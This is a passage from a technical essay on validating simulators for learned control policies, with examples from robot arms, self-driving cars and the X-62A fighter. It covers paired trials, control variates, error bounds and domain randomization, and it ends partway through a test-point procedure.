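Five hundred transitions are only ten seconds of flight, so they should come from several flights to be representative. Even then, a few flights correct the common cases but not the rare ones. Ten flights have an 89 percent chance of revealing an unexpected region that the policy enters on one flight in five, but only about a 10 percent chance if it enters the region on one flight in a hundred. Once the developers retrain the policy, the old flights no longer guarantee the ceiling.

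### Why coverage and accuracy are different questions

Good coverage makes a test informative, but the simulator may still fail it. A team could collect a million transitions near the stall and find that the simulator's error there is still 0.2. An overall test can also miss this error, so *Statistical Validation of Computer Models* (2026) proposes testing chosen subregions separately as well as the whole domain.

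The network recognized 81 percent of the images that counted as uncovered when the digits were rotated by 15 degrees, but only 31 percent of those that counted as covered at 60 degrees. Coverage alone therefore can't establish whether the network will recognize an image.

How much a gap in the validation data matters depends on why engineers expected the simulator to be accurate there. A flight simulator calculates some things from well-established laws and others from tables fitted to measurements. A lack of test data for north-east headings is harmless, because the equations of motion are the same in every direction. A gap at 30 degrees angle of attack and 15 degrees of sideslip is more worrying, because the simulator's accuracy there depends on the values in its tables. Those values may still be right, but Kay and colleagues' corrections to the F-16 model show that even values from a wind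 tunnel can be wrong.

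## Comparing the same policy in simulation and in reality

The most direct way to measure b(π), the simulator's error for a policy π, is to run the policy in both the simulator and the real system. In a *paired closed-loop trial*, a team starts both from the same state, lets the policy control each, and compares an outcome such as a win, a miss distance or a peak load factor. Repeating the trial from many starting states gives an estimate of b(π). This needs no separate measure of coverage, because the trials visit the states that the policy's actions lead to.

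### Matched starts and diverging paths

A crew cannot reach a planned speed, altitude and attitude exactly, so it is easier to fly first and then set the simulator to the recorded starting conditions. These must include fuel, wind, the opponent's software and the flight control computer's internal memory. The team should also freeze the simulator's model before the flights. If engineers tune it to reproduce a set of flights, it will match those flights even if it can't predict new ones.

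Even when the simulated and real runs start from closely matched states, their paths soon diverge. If the closed loop widens any gap by 2% at each step and the policy acts 50 times a second, a small initial mismatch grows about 20,000-fold in ten seconds. Matching the starting states ten times more closely would delay the divergence by only 2.3 seconds. In Lockheed Martin's simulated dogfights, differences of one part in a million sometimes changed the winner.

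Random disturbances also make the paths diverge. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, ran a simulated wheeled robot 1,000 times from the same position with the same controller, and 44 runs ended in a collision. If a real robot collided at this rate and its simulator showed no collisions, there would be about an even chance that 16 real runs would also show none and so not reveal the difference.

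A team should therefore run the policy several times from each start and compare the distributions of outcomes, because averages alone can mislead. If every simulated missile misses by 300 metres, while half the real ones miss by 590 metres and half by 10, the average miss distance is the same, but the real aircraft is in far more danger.

Matching the starting conditions is still worthwhile when the paths diverge, because it makes the two sets of runs equally difficult. If the real missiles started closer than the simulated ones, the policy would do worse in the aircraft than in simulation, even if the simulator were perfect.

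### Ranking and level

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still give every one of them the wrong score. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) give an example with robot arms in *SimFoundry*. Their software, released in June 2026, builds a simulated scene from a video of a real one. They compared simulated and real success rates on seven tasks, using 25 runs per policy and task. They matched the range of starting positions for each object but not always the exact positions, so the comparison is between distributions. In one task, the robot had to put a bowl on a plate and a cup in the bowl.

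| Policy | Success in reality | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 100% | 34% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 64% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.88. It measures how close the points lie to a straight line with positive slope, regardless of the line's height or steepness, so a simulator that halved every success rate would still have a correlation of 1.

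Ranawaka and colleagues also report a measure of ranking errors, the *mean maximum rank violation*. For each policy, they find the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then average these differences over all policies. The result here is zero. The simulator separates π0 and π0.5, which tied in reality, but choosing either one would give the same real success rate.

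A team using this simulator to choose a policy would have chosen well, but if they had used it to decide whether π0 was good enough to use, they would have rejected a policy that succeeded in all 25 real runs. Chance can't explain the gap, since 25 straight successes would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 89 percent.

With only three policies, even the ranking evidence is weak. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed scores would have a correlation of 0.88 or more about 16 percent of the time.

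The other tasks show that simulated and real success rates can correlate strongly even when they are far apart. On the three harder tasks, for which the team had fine-tuned the policies on real demonstrations, the two rates differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the simulated rate was never higher than the real one. On the four easier tasks, where the team used policies without fine-tuning, the average difference was 9 points. Yet the average correlations were nearly the same, at 0.90 and 0.92.

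The team raised the correlation on the harder tasks to 0.95 by starting the simulated runs with some of the work already done, for example with a drawer open. But it compared these runs with real ones in which the robot had to complete the whole task. Making the simulated task easier raised π0's simulated score at stacking dishes from 34 to 64 percent, which brought the simulated and real scores closer together without making the simulator more accurate.

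### Getting more from a few real trials

Live trials are scarce and simulated ones are cheap. *Control variates*, a standard statistical method, uses the cheap trials to correct for luck in the scarce ones. Suppose an agent flies 20 live engagements and scores 62 on average. In the simulator it averages 70 from the same 20 starts, and 74 from 10,000 other starts drawn from the same range of conditions. The 20 live starts were apparently harder than usual, so 62 is probably too low. The corrected estimate is

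62 + β(74 − 70),

where β is the amount by which the real score tends to rise when the simulated score rises by one point. With β = 0.9 the estimate is 65.6. A constant error in the simulator drops out: if every simulated score were 20 points higher, the difference in brackets would still be 4.

The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between real and simulated outcomes from matched starts. With n paired trials, k extra simulated ones and the best choice of β, the method multiplies the variance of the estimate by

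1 − ρ²k/(k + n).

If ρ is 0.9 and simulation is unlimited, the variance falls by 81 percent, which makes 20 flights as informative as about 105.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this on a self-driving car in *Sim2Val*, using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. For one measure, the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, the correlation ρ between simulated and real values was 0.995. Adding 781 simulated samples to 138 paired ones reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9 percent. Without the simulator, the same precision would have taken 807 real samples.

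On a four-legged robot, ρ was only 0.07 and the variance fell by 0.3 percent. Luo and colleagues then trained a model to predict the robot's real tracking error from the simulated error and the commanded velocity. This raised ρ to 0.62, but training the model used up 50 of the 200 pairs, so the variance fell by only about 6 percent.

This method correlates simulated and real results across starts for a single policy, whereas SimFoundry correlates them across policies. A high correlation of one kind does not imply a high correlation of the other. π0 succeeded in every real run at stacking dishes, so its real results contain no variation to correlate with the simulated ones.

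The method assumes that testers independently sample all starts, real and simulated, from the conditions in which the policy will operate. Test teams often choose difficult or dangerous starts on purpose, and the estimate then applies to that mix of starts. It also describes only the average, so it could miss rare crashes.

### Correcting simulated flights with other policies' data

Control variates require real flights with the policy. Before the first such flight, a team can use real data from other pilots or policies to reweight the simulated flights, as Katdare and colleagues do with density ratios. Suppose a policy earns 1 point per step in ordinary flight and 0.5 near the stall. It spends 20 percent of its simulated time near the stall, but the team estimates from the real data that it would spend 40 percent there in the aircraft. The team then gives each simulated step near the stall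 a weight of 2 and every other step a weight of 0.75, which lowers the estimated average from 0.9 to 0.8.

This method cut the simulator's mean squared error by about 60 percent in a robot-arm test, but the test was modest. People moved the arm by remote control to collect data across its workspace, and the evaluated controller was a conventional one that moved the arm to 10 locations. In the tests that used one simulator in place of reality, the estimates got worse as the evaluated policy differed more from the one that had collected the data, and much worse once the two simulated systems differed by more than 60 percent.

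The method also has high variance, and Katdare and colleagues leave confidence intervals to future work. It could help a team decide whether a policy is worth flying, but there is too little evidence to use it in place of real flights.

### Limits on the gap

A safety case may need an upper limit on the simulator's error as well as an average. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) measured such a limit for small wheeled robots. They sent a robot to random positions, gave it random commands and compared its state one time step later with a simple model's prediction. The largest difference in 600 trials was 0.198, on a scale that combines metres and radians. The chance that 600 random trials would all miss the worst 0.5 percent of cases is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So with 95 percent confidence, no more than 0.5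 percent of new trials drawn in the same way would exceed 0.198.

The team then added a random disturbance of up to 0.198 to every simulated step and searched for a controller that still reached its goal without hitting anything. That controller succeeded in all 40 further runs on real robots, and a controller designed in the same way for a four-legged robot succeeded in all 10. These results are encouraging, but they are also consistent with failure rates of up to about 7 percent for the first controller and 26 percent for the second.

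The limit applies to a single step. If steps exceeded it independently of one another, a run of 200 steps would have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one that did. The limit also applies to random states and commands, while a controller chooses its own. A policy that visited the worst cases 40 times as often as the random trials did could exceed the limit on up to 20 percent of its steps. Finally, the limit applies to the environment where the team measured it. A companion paper, *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022), distinguished environments by the size of the gap.

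Sangeerth and colleagues estimate a limit that varies with the state and the command, so it still shows where a model is poor. So far they have used it to compare a simple model with a more detailed simulator, not with a real robot.

A team with a finished policy could instead apply the 600-trial reasoning to whole flights. If the policy flies 59 engagements from random starts and the simulator's predicted score is never off by more than 8 points, the team can be 95 percent confident that the error will exceed 8 points in no more than 5 percent of future engagements under the same conditions. Lowering that share to 1 percent would take 299 such engagements.

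A maximum depends on one extreme case. A *quantile curve* is more informative because it shows the error that the simulator stays below in half of all scenarios, in 90 percent of them, and so on. Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025), in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*, construct one that allows for limited data. For each scenario, they calculate a range that probably contains the true real-world value and measure the distance from the simulated result to the furthest point in that range. They then sort these worst-case differences. Because some ranges will miss the true value, they use a slightly higher percentile than the one they want a limit for. If the ranges contain the true value 87 percent of the time, the limit for 90 percent of scenarios is the 91.3rd percentile of the sorted differences.

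They applied the method to four language models that simulated people's answers to 235 survey questions. Every model did better than uniformly random answers on more than 80 percent of the questions, but each had large errors on its worst questions that an average could have hidden. Even with 235 questions, the guaranteed share of questions was about 10 percentage points lower than the nominal share.

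Few flight programmes could make real flights from that many starts, and the method needs more than one flight from each. If an agent flew once from each start and survived half its flights, we could not tell whether it had an even chance from every start or would always fail from half of them. Lin and colleagues also assume independent scenarios and do not yet cover simulators whose outputs depend on one another over time, so they would have to extend the method before it could support claims about flight.

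### The Air Combat Evolution flights

Public information about learned policies on a real fighter comes mainly from the X-62A, and DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme was best placed to run paired trials. *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022, when four developers flew different algorithms with simulated weapons. The programme manager acknowledged that the flights differed from simulation, but DARPA did not publish which quantities differed, by how much or for which algorithms.

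The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). In September 2023, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such test in the air. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights.

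This is good evidence that the team could test the agents safely, but weak evidence about the simulator's accuracy, because a safety pilot has no reason to intervene when an aircraft merely turns more slowly than predicted. Asked who won, the programme manager told reporters that the question did not capture the nuance of the testing, and that the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely (Defense One, 2024).

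The agent's win over a human pilot in the AlphaDogfight Trials could not serve as the simulated half of a comparison, even if DARPA had published the live score. According to The Washington Times (2024), the agent in the simulator had not yet learned to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, so the live agents faced a different task.

The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. It is unclear from the public accounts how much of this change was to the agents rather than the software around them, or whether the simulator changed too. If the agents changed between flights, the 21 flights did not all test the same policy. DARPA may have made paired comparisons internally, but its publications do not show how accurately the simulator predicted any agent's performance.

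### After retraining

When developers retrain a policy, an earlier paired trial no longer measures the simulator's error for that policy. Retraining changes the states the policy visits, and training in the simulator also tends to exploit errors that make the policy look better than it is. Ranawaka and colleagues trained versions of the same two policies on simulated demonstrations, on real ones and on both. The table shows success rates for π0 at stacking dishes and for π0.5 at putting a marker in a drawer.

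| Training data | π0, simulation | π0, reality | π0.5, simulation | π0.5, reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated only | 92% | 96% | 60% | 20% |
| Real only | 34% | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| Both | 76% | 100% | 60% | 92% |

A team that had tested only the version of π0.5 trained on real data would have found the simulated score 40 points too low. If the team had then added 40 points to the simulated score of the version trained in simulation, it would have predicted success in every real run, but that version succeeded in only 20 percent of them.

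The simulator also failed to rank the versions correctly. Across three tasks and two policies, the version trained in simulation scored higher in the simulator than the one trained on real data in five of six comparisons, and the two tied in the other. In reality, the version trained on real data was better in all six, though by only 4 points in two of them. The high correlations reported earlier therefore do not extend to comparisons between differently trained versions of a policy.

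Part of the reversal may come from how the team selected its policies. For those trained in simulation, it kept the saved version with the best simulated score, which inflates that score. For the policies trained on real images, the simulated images may also have been unlike the training data. In either case, the error changed with the training even though the simulated scene stayed the same.

*Sim-to-Real* (2018) describes several learned gaits for a four-legged robot, only some of which worked on the real machine.

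A retrained policy therefore needs real trials of its own, but recordings of the old flights remain valid measurements of the aircraft in the states they cover. Luo and colleagues also propose using an earlier policy's logged results, instead of simulated ones, as the control variate. If the old and new policies tend to do worse from the same starting conditions, the old results could reduce the number of new flights needed, even if the new policy scores much higher or lower overall.

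## Whether domain randomization can replace validation

A policy trained in one simulator can depend on that simulator's errors. *Domain randomization* trains the policy in many versions of the simulator, in the hope that the real system will behave like one more version. If it does, a team might not need to know where any single version is wrong.

The idea is older than deep learning. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to simulated sensors and actuators, then transferred the learned controller to a real robot. Muratore and colleagues call this arguably the first such transfer. Jakobi later argued that "it does not matter how inaccurate or incomplete" a simulation is, as long as controllers reliably succeed in it. Taken literally, this claim would make validation unnecessary.

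### The algorithm

1. Engineers choose which parameters of the simulator to vary, such as mass, centre of gravity, control effectiveness, actuator delay and sensor noise. Together these form a list of numbers, ξ.
2. They choose a range for each parameter, or more generally a probability distribution p(ξ).
3. At the start of each training episode, the software draws one ξ at random and keeps it until the episode ends.
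4. The learning algorithm updates a single policy using episodes from all the versions.

If J_ξ(π) is the score of policy π in version ξ, training maximizes the average

J_DR(π) = E[J_ξ(π)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ).

Researchers most commonly draw new parameters once per episode, though Muratore and colleagues note that this choice has no rigorous justification. Drawing them at every step makes learning much noisier. Some teams keep the parameters fixed during an episode and apply random forces at each step.

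### Robust policies and policies with memory

Domain randomization can produce two kinds of policy. Suppose a policy has to remove a pitch error e, and a command u reduces the error by bu. The control effectiveness b varies between versions of the simulator but always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. A policy without memory could set u = e. Each step then multiplies the error by 1 − b, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the size of the error at least halves. This policy is *robust* because it works for every b in the range without estimating b.

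A policy with memory can work out b after its first command by comparing the new error with the old one. It can then set u = e/b, which removes the rest of the error in one step. Recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from earlier steps, can learn to do this because b stays the same throughout each training episode.

Domain randomization has had some impressive successes on real hardware. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), it enabled a robot hand with 24 joints to turn objects using camera images, and later to manipulate a Rubik's cube. For the cube, the developers used a version that widens the randomization ranges as the policy improves.

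### The argument in three premises

The case for relying on randomization instead of validation needs three premises:

- The real system behaves like some version in the randomized family.
- Training has included enough episodes in versions like that one.
- A good average score across the family means a good score in that version.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) states that a policy will be able to perform if the chosen range covers the true dynamics. Using simulation alone, a team can check how well training covered that range and how much scores vary within it, but it can check whether the range includes the real system only with real data.

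### When no version has the right structure

Randomization changes the parameter values in a simulator's equations but usually does not change the equations themselves. *World Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a physics engine that treats all bodies as rigid, so it cannot produce soft contacts at any setting of friction or mass.

In the pitch example, suppose the real aircraft responds one step late and no version of the simulator includes this delay. With u = e, the loop is now stable only if b is below 1. If the real b is 1.5, the error oscillates and grows by about 22 percent per step, even though 1.5 is within the range and the policy worked for it in training.

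Domain randomization can also leave errors in an aerodynamic table uncorrected. Kay and colleagues found that the F-16 wind tunnel data made the simulated aircraft roll the wrong way at some high angles of attack. Multiplying those entries by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 would have produced thousands of simulators in which the aircraft still rolled the wrong way at those angles.

Domain randomization can also fail when the real value of b stays within the range but changes from one state to another. Suppose b is 0.6 in ordinary flight and 1.4 near the stall. A policy with memory identifies 0.6 and sets u = e/0.6. Near the stall, this multiplies the error by −1.33 at each step, so the aircraft becomes unstable unless the policy revises its estimate, which training would not have taught it to do if b was constant within each simulator. The robust policy u = e multiplies the error by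 −0.4 and remains stable. Checking that each measurement falls between the simulators' highest and lowest predictions would not reveal this problem, so the check must be whether a single version of the simulator matches the whole flight.

*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* reports that in a 2018 project on four-legged robots, randomizing the dynamics was not enough to get learned gaits to work on the physical robot. The team first had to improve its actuator model, and then randomized the remaining uncertainty.

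A family of simulators can still help even when its structure is wrong. If the engineers in the delay example had let b range from 0.5 to 3, u = e would have failed in training, because it doubles the error at each step when b = 3. The best compromise for the wider range is u = 0.57e, which is gentle enough to stay stable at b = 1.5 with the one-step delay, even though training included no delay. Aljalbout and colleagues say that domain randomization can reduce every kind of reality gap, and they cite work that uses real data to choose ranges that compensate for unmodelled effects.

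But this protection fails when the delay is two steps, because u = 0.57e is then unstable too. The team can't find this limit in the simulator, so it has to measure the delay, or at least the aircraft's response to quick commands, to know whether the policy is gentle enough.

### Ranges without data and parameters that vary together

Engineers often randomize a parameter over a range that looks reasonable, such as plus or minus 10 percent. That range may be far too wide for an aircraft's mass, which the ground crew can measure, and far too narrow for its control effectiveness near the stall. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) warns that results can depend heavily on the choice of parameters and ranges, which engineers usually have to tune by hand for each problem.

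Most simple schemes also draw each parameter independently. *GzDRL*, for example, scaled a drone's mass, inertia and actuator response times separately, although adding mass to a real drone usually increases its inertia too. Heavy weapons under a fighter's wings raise its mass, roll inertia and drag, and may shift its centre of gravity. If training draws these four parameters independently and uniformly, all four will be in the top fifth of their ranges in only one episode in 625, even though a squadron might fly with such a load every day.

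Drawing parameters independently also creates aircraft that cannot exist, such as a heavily loaded one with very little inertia. Training the policy to handle them lowers its performance. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first, then randomizing only the remaining uncertainty, with plausible ranges and dependencies between parameters.

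### Training coverage and misleading averages

Even if the real aircraft is in the family, training may rarely have included anything like it. Suppose a simulated version is similar enough if each parameter is within a band one tenth as wide as its range. With six independent parameters, one mission in a million qualifies, so a billion simulated missions would include about 1,000 close matches. With ten parameters, a billion missions would probably include none. A neural network can generalize between versions, so it may not need close matches, but adding parameters makes the task harder because close matches become rarer.

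The average score can also hide failures. If a policy falls short of the best possible score by an average of 1 point across 100 equally likely versions, it could be perfect in 99 of them and fall 100 points short in the other, and the real aircraft could be like that one. *Physical AI* therefore recommends reporting performance for groups of conditions as well as the average.

Engineers can largely determine in simulation whether a policy works across the family of randomized simulators. They can freeze the policy, test it in new versions of the simulator and search for the parameters that make it fail. If it does well throughout the family, they don't need to know which version the real aircraft resembles, but they still need to know that it resembles one of them.

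*GzDRL* (2026), which describes software for training robots in simulation, compares two policies for balancing a pendulum on a drone. One was trained with fixed parameters and the other with parameters that varied by up to 10 percent. In 1,000 simulated episodes with randomized parameters, the policy from randomized training earned an average of 643 points and the other 440. Randomized training therefore gave a large benefit across simulations with randomized parameters, but the test provides no evidence about a real drone.

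### The price of wide ranges

Making every randomization range very wide leads to a more cautious policy. In the pitch example, if the real aircraft has b = 1 and no delay, u = e removes the whole error in one step, while u = 0.57e leaves 43 percent of it. An aircraft that has to dodge a missile may not have time for the gentler correction.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports the same trade-off in walking policies for a humanoid robot. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow randomization ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with intermediate ones that the researchers had tuned to balance robustness and accuracy. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared four widths across several simulated tasks and learning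 algorithms. Narrow randomization often helped when the test conditions were centred on the nominal simulator, but widening it could reduce the gain. The best width depended on both the task and the algorithm, so ranges that work for one project may not work for another.

### More states to validate

Randomization also changes which states the policy visits during training. Suppose a certain pull raises the angle of attack from 5 to 17 degrees in the nominal simulator. If control effectiveness is drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 1.5 times its nominal value, the same pull ends anywhere from 11 to 23 degrees. If the validation data stop at 20 degrees, a quarter of these pulls go past that limit. The policy then learns from table entries that nobody has checked, although the same pull in the nominal simulator would have stayed within the data.

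This wider experience can be useful because it teaches the policy to recover from unusual states, but it also gives the simulator's errors in those states more influence on what the policy learns. Varying the effectiveness changes how often the aircraft passes 20 degrees without making the simulator more accurate beyond that angle.

A policy with memory may visit additional states because it can learn more about the aircraft by testing it. For example, a sharp stick movement at the start of an engagement might reveal the control effectiveness. Such a movement is useful only if the simulated response is accurate, so engineers should look for unusual commands in the opening seconds of rollouts and include them in validation.

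### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, bound how far a policy trained by domain randomization falls short of the best possible policy for the real system. With M possible simulators, runs of H steps and a reward of at most 1 per step, the shortfall in total reward grows no faster than

D√(M³H log(MH)).

D is the *diameter*, a limit on the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Because the bound grows more slowly than H, the loss per step shrinks towards zero as runs get longer. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one state and action, the loss grows even more slowly, as a power of log H.

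Chen and colleagues' proof starts by constructing a policy with memory that loses at most C in every simulator. When the simulators differ clearly, this policy tries the most informative actions, eliminates simulators that don't fit and then follows the best policy for the one that remains. The policy from domain randomization has the best average performance, so its average loss is also at most C. Since no loss can be negative, its loss in any one of M equally likely simulators is at most MC. For a continuous range of parameters, the bound replaces M with one divided by the probability of drawing a simulator close to reality, and adds a small term for the remaining difference.

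These results rest on strong assumptions:

- One of the simulators is exactly the real system.
- Training finds the best possible policy with memory for the whole family.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite, though they can be very large.
- The diameter is limited.
- For a continuous family, there is some probability of drawing a version close to reality, and the policy's score changes smoothly among such versions.

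An aircraft violates several of these. Its stick positions are continuous, and *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) reports finding no such bound that holds without a finite set of actions. More seriously, an aircraft that has hit the ground cannot return to flight, so its diameter is infinite. Chen and colleagues prove that without a limited diameter, the loss can be proportional to the length of the run, so their guarantee doesn't cover crashes.

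The bound is also too loose for a short engagement. With 10 simulators, a diameter of 50 steps and the bound's unstated constant set to 1, it stays above the largest possible loss for about 50 million steps, or 12 days of continuous flight at 50 steps a second. The result is more useful for showing why memory matters than for certifying a policy.

Even a small loss in this sense wouldn't validate the simulated score. Suppose a policy is the best possible in every version, but scores 90 in half of them and 50 in the other half. Its average is 70, which is wrong by 20 points whichever half contains the real aircraft. The team has learned a range of scores, which is informative only if the family includes the real aircraft.

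### Fitting the family to real data

*Offline domain randomization* uses real recordings to choose the distribution of parameters before training begins. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse a method that picks the distribution under which the recorded transitions are most probable. It maximizes

Σ log E[P_ξ(s′ | s,a)], with ξ drawn from p(ξ),

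where the sum runs over recorded states s, actions a and next states s′. They cite experiments in which such methods transferred better than uniform ranges chosen by hand.

Fickinger and colleagues prove that as the amount of data grows, the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. In that limit the method no longer randomizes and is ordinary estimation of the simulator's parameters. The proof requires that the simulator family include the real system, that the predictions change continuously with the parameters, and that the data be independent samples from the real system, though they show that a weaker condition on the sampling is enough for most purposes. The recordings must also contain states and actions that distinguish the true parameters from all others.

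That last condition requires coverage, which the recordings of the pilot with fixed habits in the earlier example don't provide. If the nose-up acceleration at speed v and pull u is αv + βu, those recordings determine only that α + 0.5β = 0.7. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with such data the method converges to the set of distributions that fit equally well, but the data can't be used to tell which one is right.

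Randomization is useful here because engineers can vary α and β together along the line that fits the recordings, so that the policy has to handle every response consistent with the data. Choosing a single point on the line would hide the uncertainty.

If the real system is outside the family, the fit converges to the version that matches the recordings best. Fickinger and colleagues' proof then limits the policy's loss to its loss in the fitted simulator plus

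2H²Δ,

where Δ is the largest total variation error of the fitted simulator in any state and action. For a 20-second engagement of 1,000 steps, this term alone exceeds the largest possible loss unless Δ is below 0.0005. Calculating Δ would also require real data, or some well-founded assumption, for every state and action. Validation has moved into the formula.

### Checking whether reality looks like another version

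In *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real*, Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2021) tested the central premise more directly for camera images. If real images look like one more variant of the simulated ones, the policy's network should respond to them much as it responds to simulated ones.

The team trained 60 policies to lift a small cube with a robot arm, using 20 schemes that varied textures, lighting and camera positions to different degrees. For each policy, they recorded the network's activations in its training simulator and fitted a probability distribution to them. They fed the network real images and calculated how probable the resulting activations were under that distribution. A low probability meant that the real images looked unlike the simulated training images. They also scored each policy in simulated scenes it had not seen in training, rescaled both scores from 0 to 1 across the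 60 policies, and multiplied them.

To test whether the combined score predicted real success, the team ran every policy on the robot for 49 attempts, then repeated the whole evaluation, which took about 130 hours in all. Success rates ranged from 0 to 92 percent. Across 225 comparisons with different settings and measures of success, the combined score ranked the policies better than simulation alone in 87 percent and better than the image check alone in 86 percent. Computing the score required only 100 real images from a scripted demonstration, and 64 images of starting positions worked about as well.

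Adding the image check improved the rank correlation with real success by an average of 53 percent when the test scenes had no randomization, but by only 5 percent when they were heavily randomized. So for this task, a heavily randomized simulated test already contained most of the useful information about ranking, which supports the defenders of randomization.

The method can be used to choose among policies but not to accept or reject one, because it rescales each score so that the best policy in a group gets a 1 and the worst gets a 0, however good or bad the group is. The team varied only visual properties and left mass and friction to future work. A still image also contains no information about how the system responds to a command.

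A similar check for dynamics would use real transitions instead of images. Muratore and colleagues describe one by Zhang and colleagues (2020), who trained a motion-prediction model in the same randomized simulator as the policy, then measured the probability it assigned to a fixed set of real trajectories. Such a check needs recordings from the states and commands that matter for the policy, the same recordings that ordinary validation requires.

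### Have Remy

Have Remy, the missile-evasion project, is the most prominent public case of relying on domain randomization for a fighter aircraft. According to Aerospace America, it aimed to show that agents could learn in simplified, randomized simulations and then transfer their skills to the X-62A. This approach assumes that the range of simulated dynamics includes the real aircraft's. James Wang described the hope that real-world dynamics would be "some intersection of all the domain randomizations you've done in training".

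Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents, and the best performers moved from low- to medium- to high-fidelity simulations. In the high-fidelity simulations, students from the test pilot school sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to fly. The team chose at least five agents for about six flights in autumn 2025, which Lockheed Martin says included over 100 test points.

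Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) describes a test with simulated missiles. The aircraft received a warning of a surface-to-air missile, and the agent manoeuvred without any action by the pilot. Most of the manoeuvres the crews saw were familiar, such as weaving, or rolling upside down and pulling. Some were not standard missile evasion, and the strangest was a left turn at negative g that continued into a dive.

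Wang and two other participants judged the transfer a success, but not by how many missiles the agents evaded, since evasion was impossible in some scenarios. Lockheed Martin also claims "robust sim-to-real transfer" and says engineers could recreate the agents' real behaviour in simulation and send updates to the aircraft within hours.

These claims deserve some weight. Several agents flew a real fighter through violent manoeuvres, so the result does not depend on one lucky policy. The crews who flew with them were trained to notice when an aircraft behaves unexpectedly, and they were satisfied. If randomization had failed badly, they would probably have noticed.

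The public accounts leave out what an outsider would need to test the premises:

- **The family.** Nobody has published which parameters the team varied, over what ranges, or whether they varied together. Aerospace America describes randomized scenarios, while Wang speaks of dynamics. Varying only the missile's starting position would leave every error in the flight model unchanged.
- **The comparison.** Lockheed Martin mentions monitoring algorithms that characterize how well agents replicate their simulated performance in flight, so it may have suitable measurements that it has not released.
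- **The definition of success.** The accounts do not say how closely a flight had to match the simulation, or how many test points met that standard.
- **The versions flown.** The Aviationist notes that it is unclear whether the team alternated between flying and retraining or went through the process once. If the agents changed between flights, the 100 test points are divided among more policies than the five or so that the team selected.

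Even if the test points were divided equally, each of the five agents would have only about 20. If an agent succeeded on all 20 and the results were independent, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. The five had also won a competition among dozens of agents, decided by simulated scores, so those scores were probably too high.

The missing information matters most for the negative-g turn. If every simulator used the same aerodynamic table at negative angles of attack, perhaps scaled up or down, an agent could succeed in all of them and still rely on an error they share. The flight provided real data on that manoeuvre, so comparing the recorded path with the simulated ones would show whether the family of simulators included the aircraft's actual response, at least for that turn.

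The answer will matter beyond one testbed if the method contributes to DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme, as Wang and another participant, Young Wu, expect. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 under that programme. The jet is one of a group of standard aircraft modified for such tests.

### Validating a family of simulators

Domain randomization can reduce the data needed for validation because the simulator no longer has to be accurate to within a few percent. In the earlier example of random changes to a pull, measuring the pull's effect with a standard error of 0.05 took 10,000 samples, or 200 seconds of flight. For a policy that works at any effectiveness between 0.5 and 1.5, a standard error of 0.25 is enough if the estimate is close to 1. That takes 400 samples, or 8 seconds. The validated region may also grow, since states where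 the nominal simulator is 20 percent wrong can be acceptable if the randomized simulators include the correct response.

Domain randomization reduces the need for validation only for errors that the engineers thought of varying. They still have to test with the policy's own commands, at full size and speed, to look for missing delays, wrong signs and effects that change from state to state. They also have to check the simulator in the extra states that randomization brings into training. The average score across the randomized simulators does not predict the score on one aircraft, so they need paired trials of the finished policy to estimate its real performance.

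Engineers can begin much of this work with existing recordings. They can take flights not used to set the ranges and search for one set of parameters that reproduces each flight from beginning to end, within measurement noise. If they need one set for ordinary flight and another near the stall, the equations are missing something, and widening the ranges may only hide the problem.

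## Choosing live test points from the states the policy reaches

A flight programme may have 40 live test points for a policy that has flown millions of simulated missions. Once the policy is finished, the team can run it in the simulator, see which states it reaches, and use most of the test points in those states. This is a better way to choose test points than spreading them over the starting conditions of a trial, as planners usually do.

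### The procedure

1. Freeze the policy and the simulator, then run the policy thousands of times from realistic starting conditions and against varied opponents.
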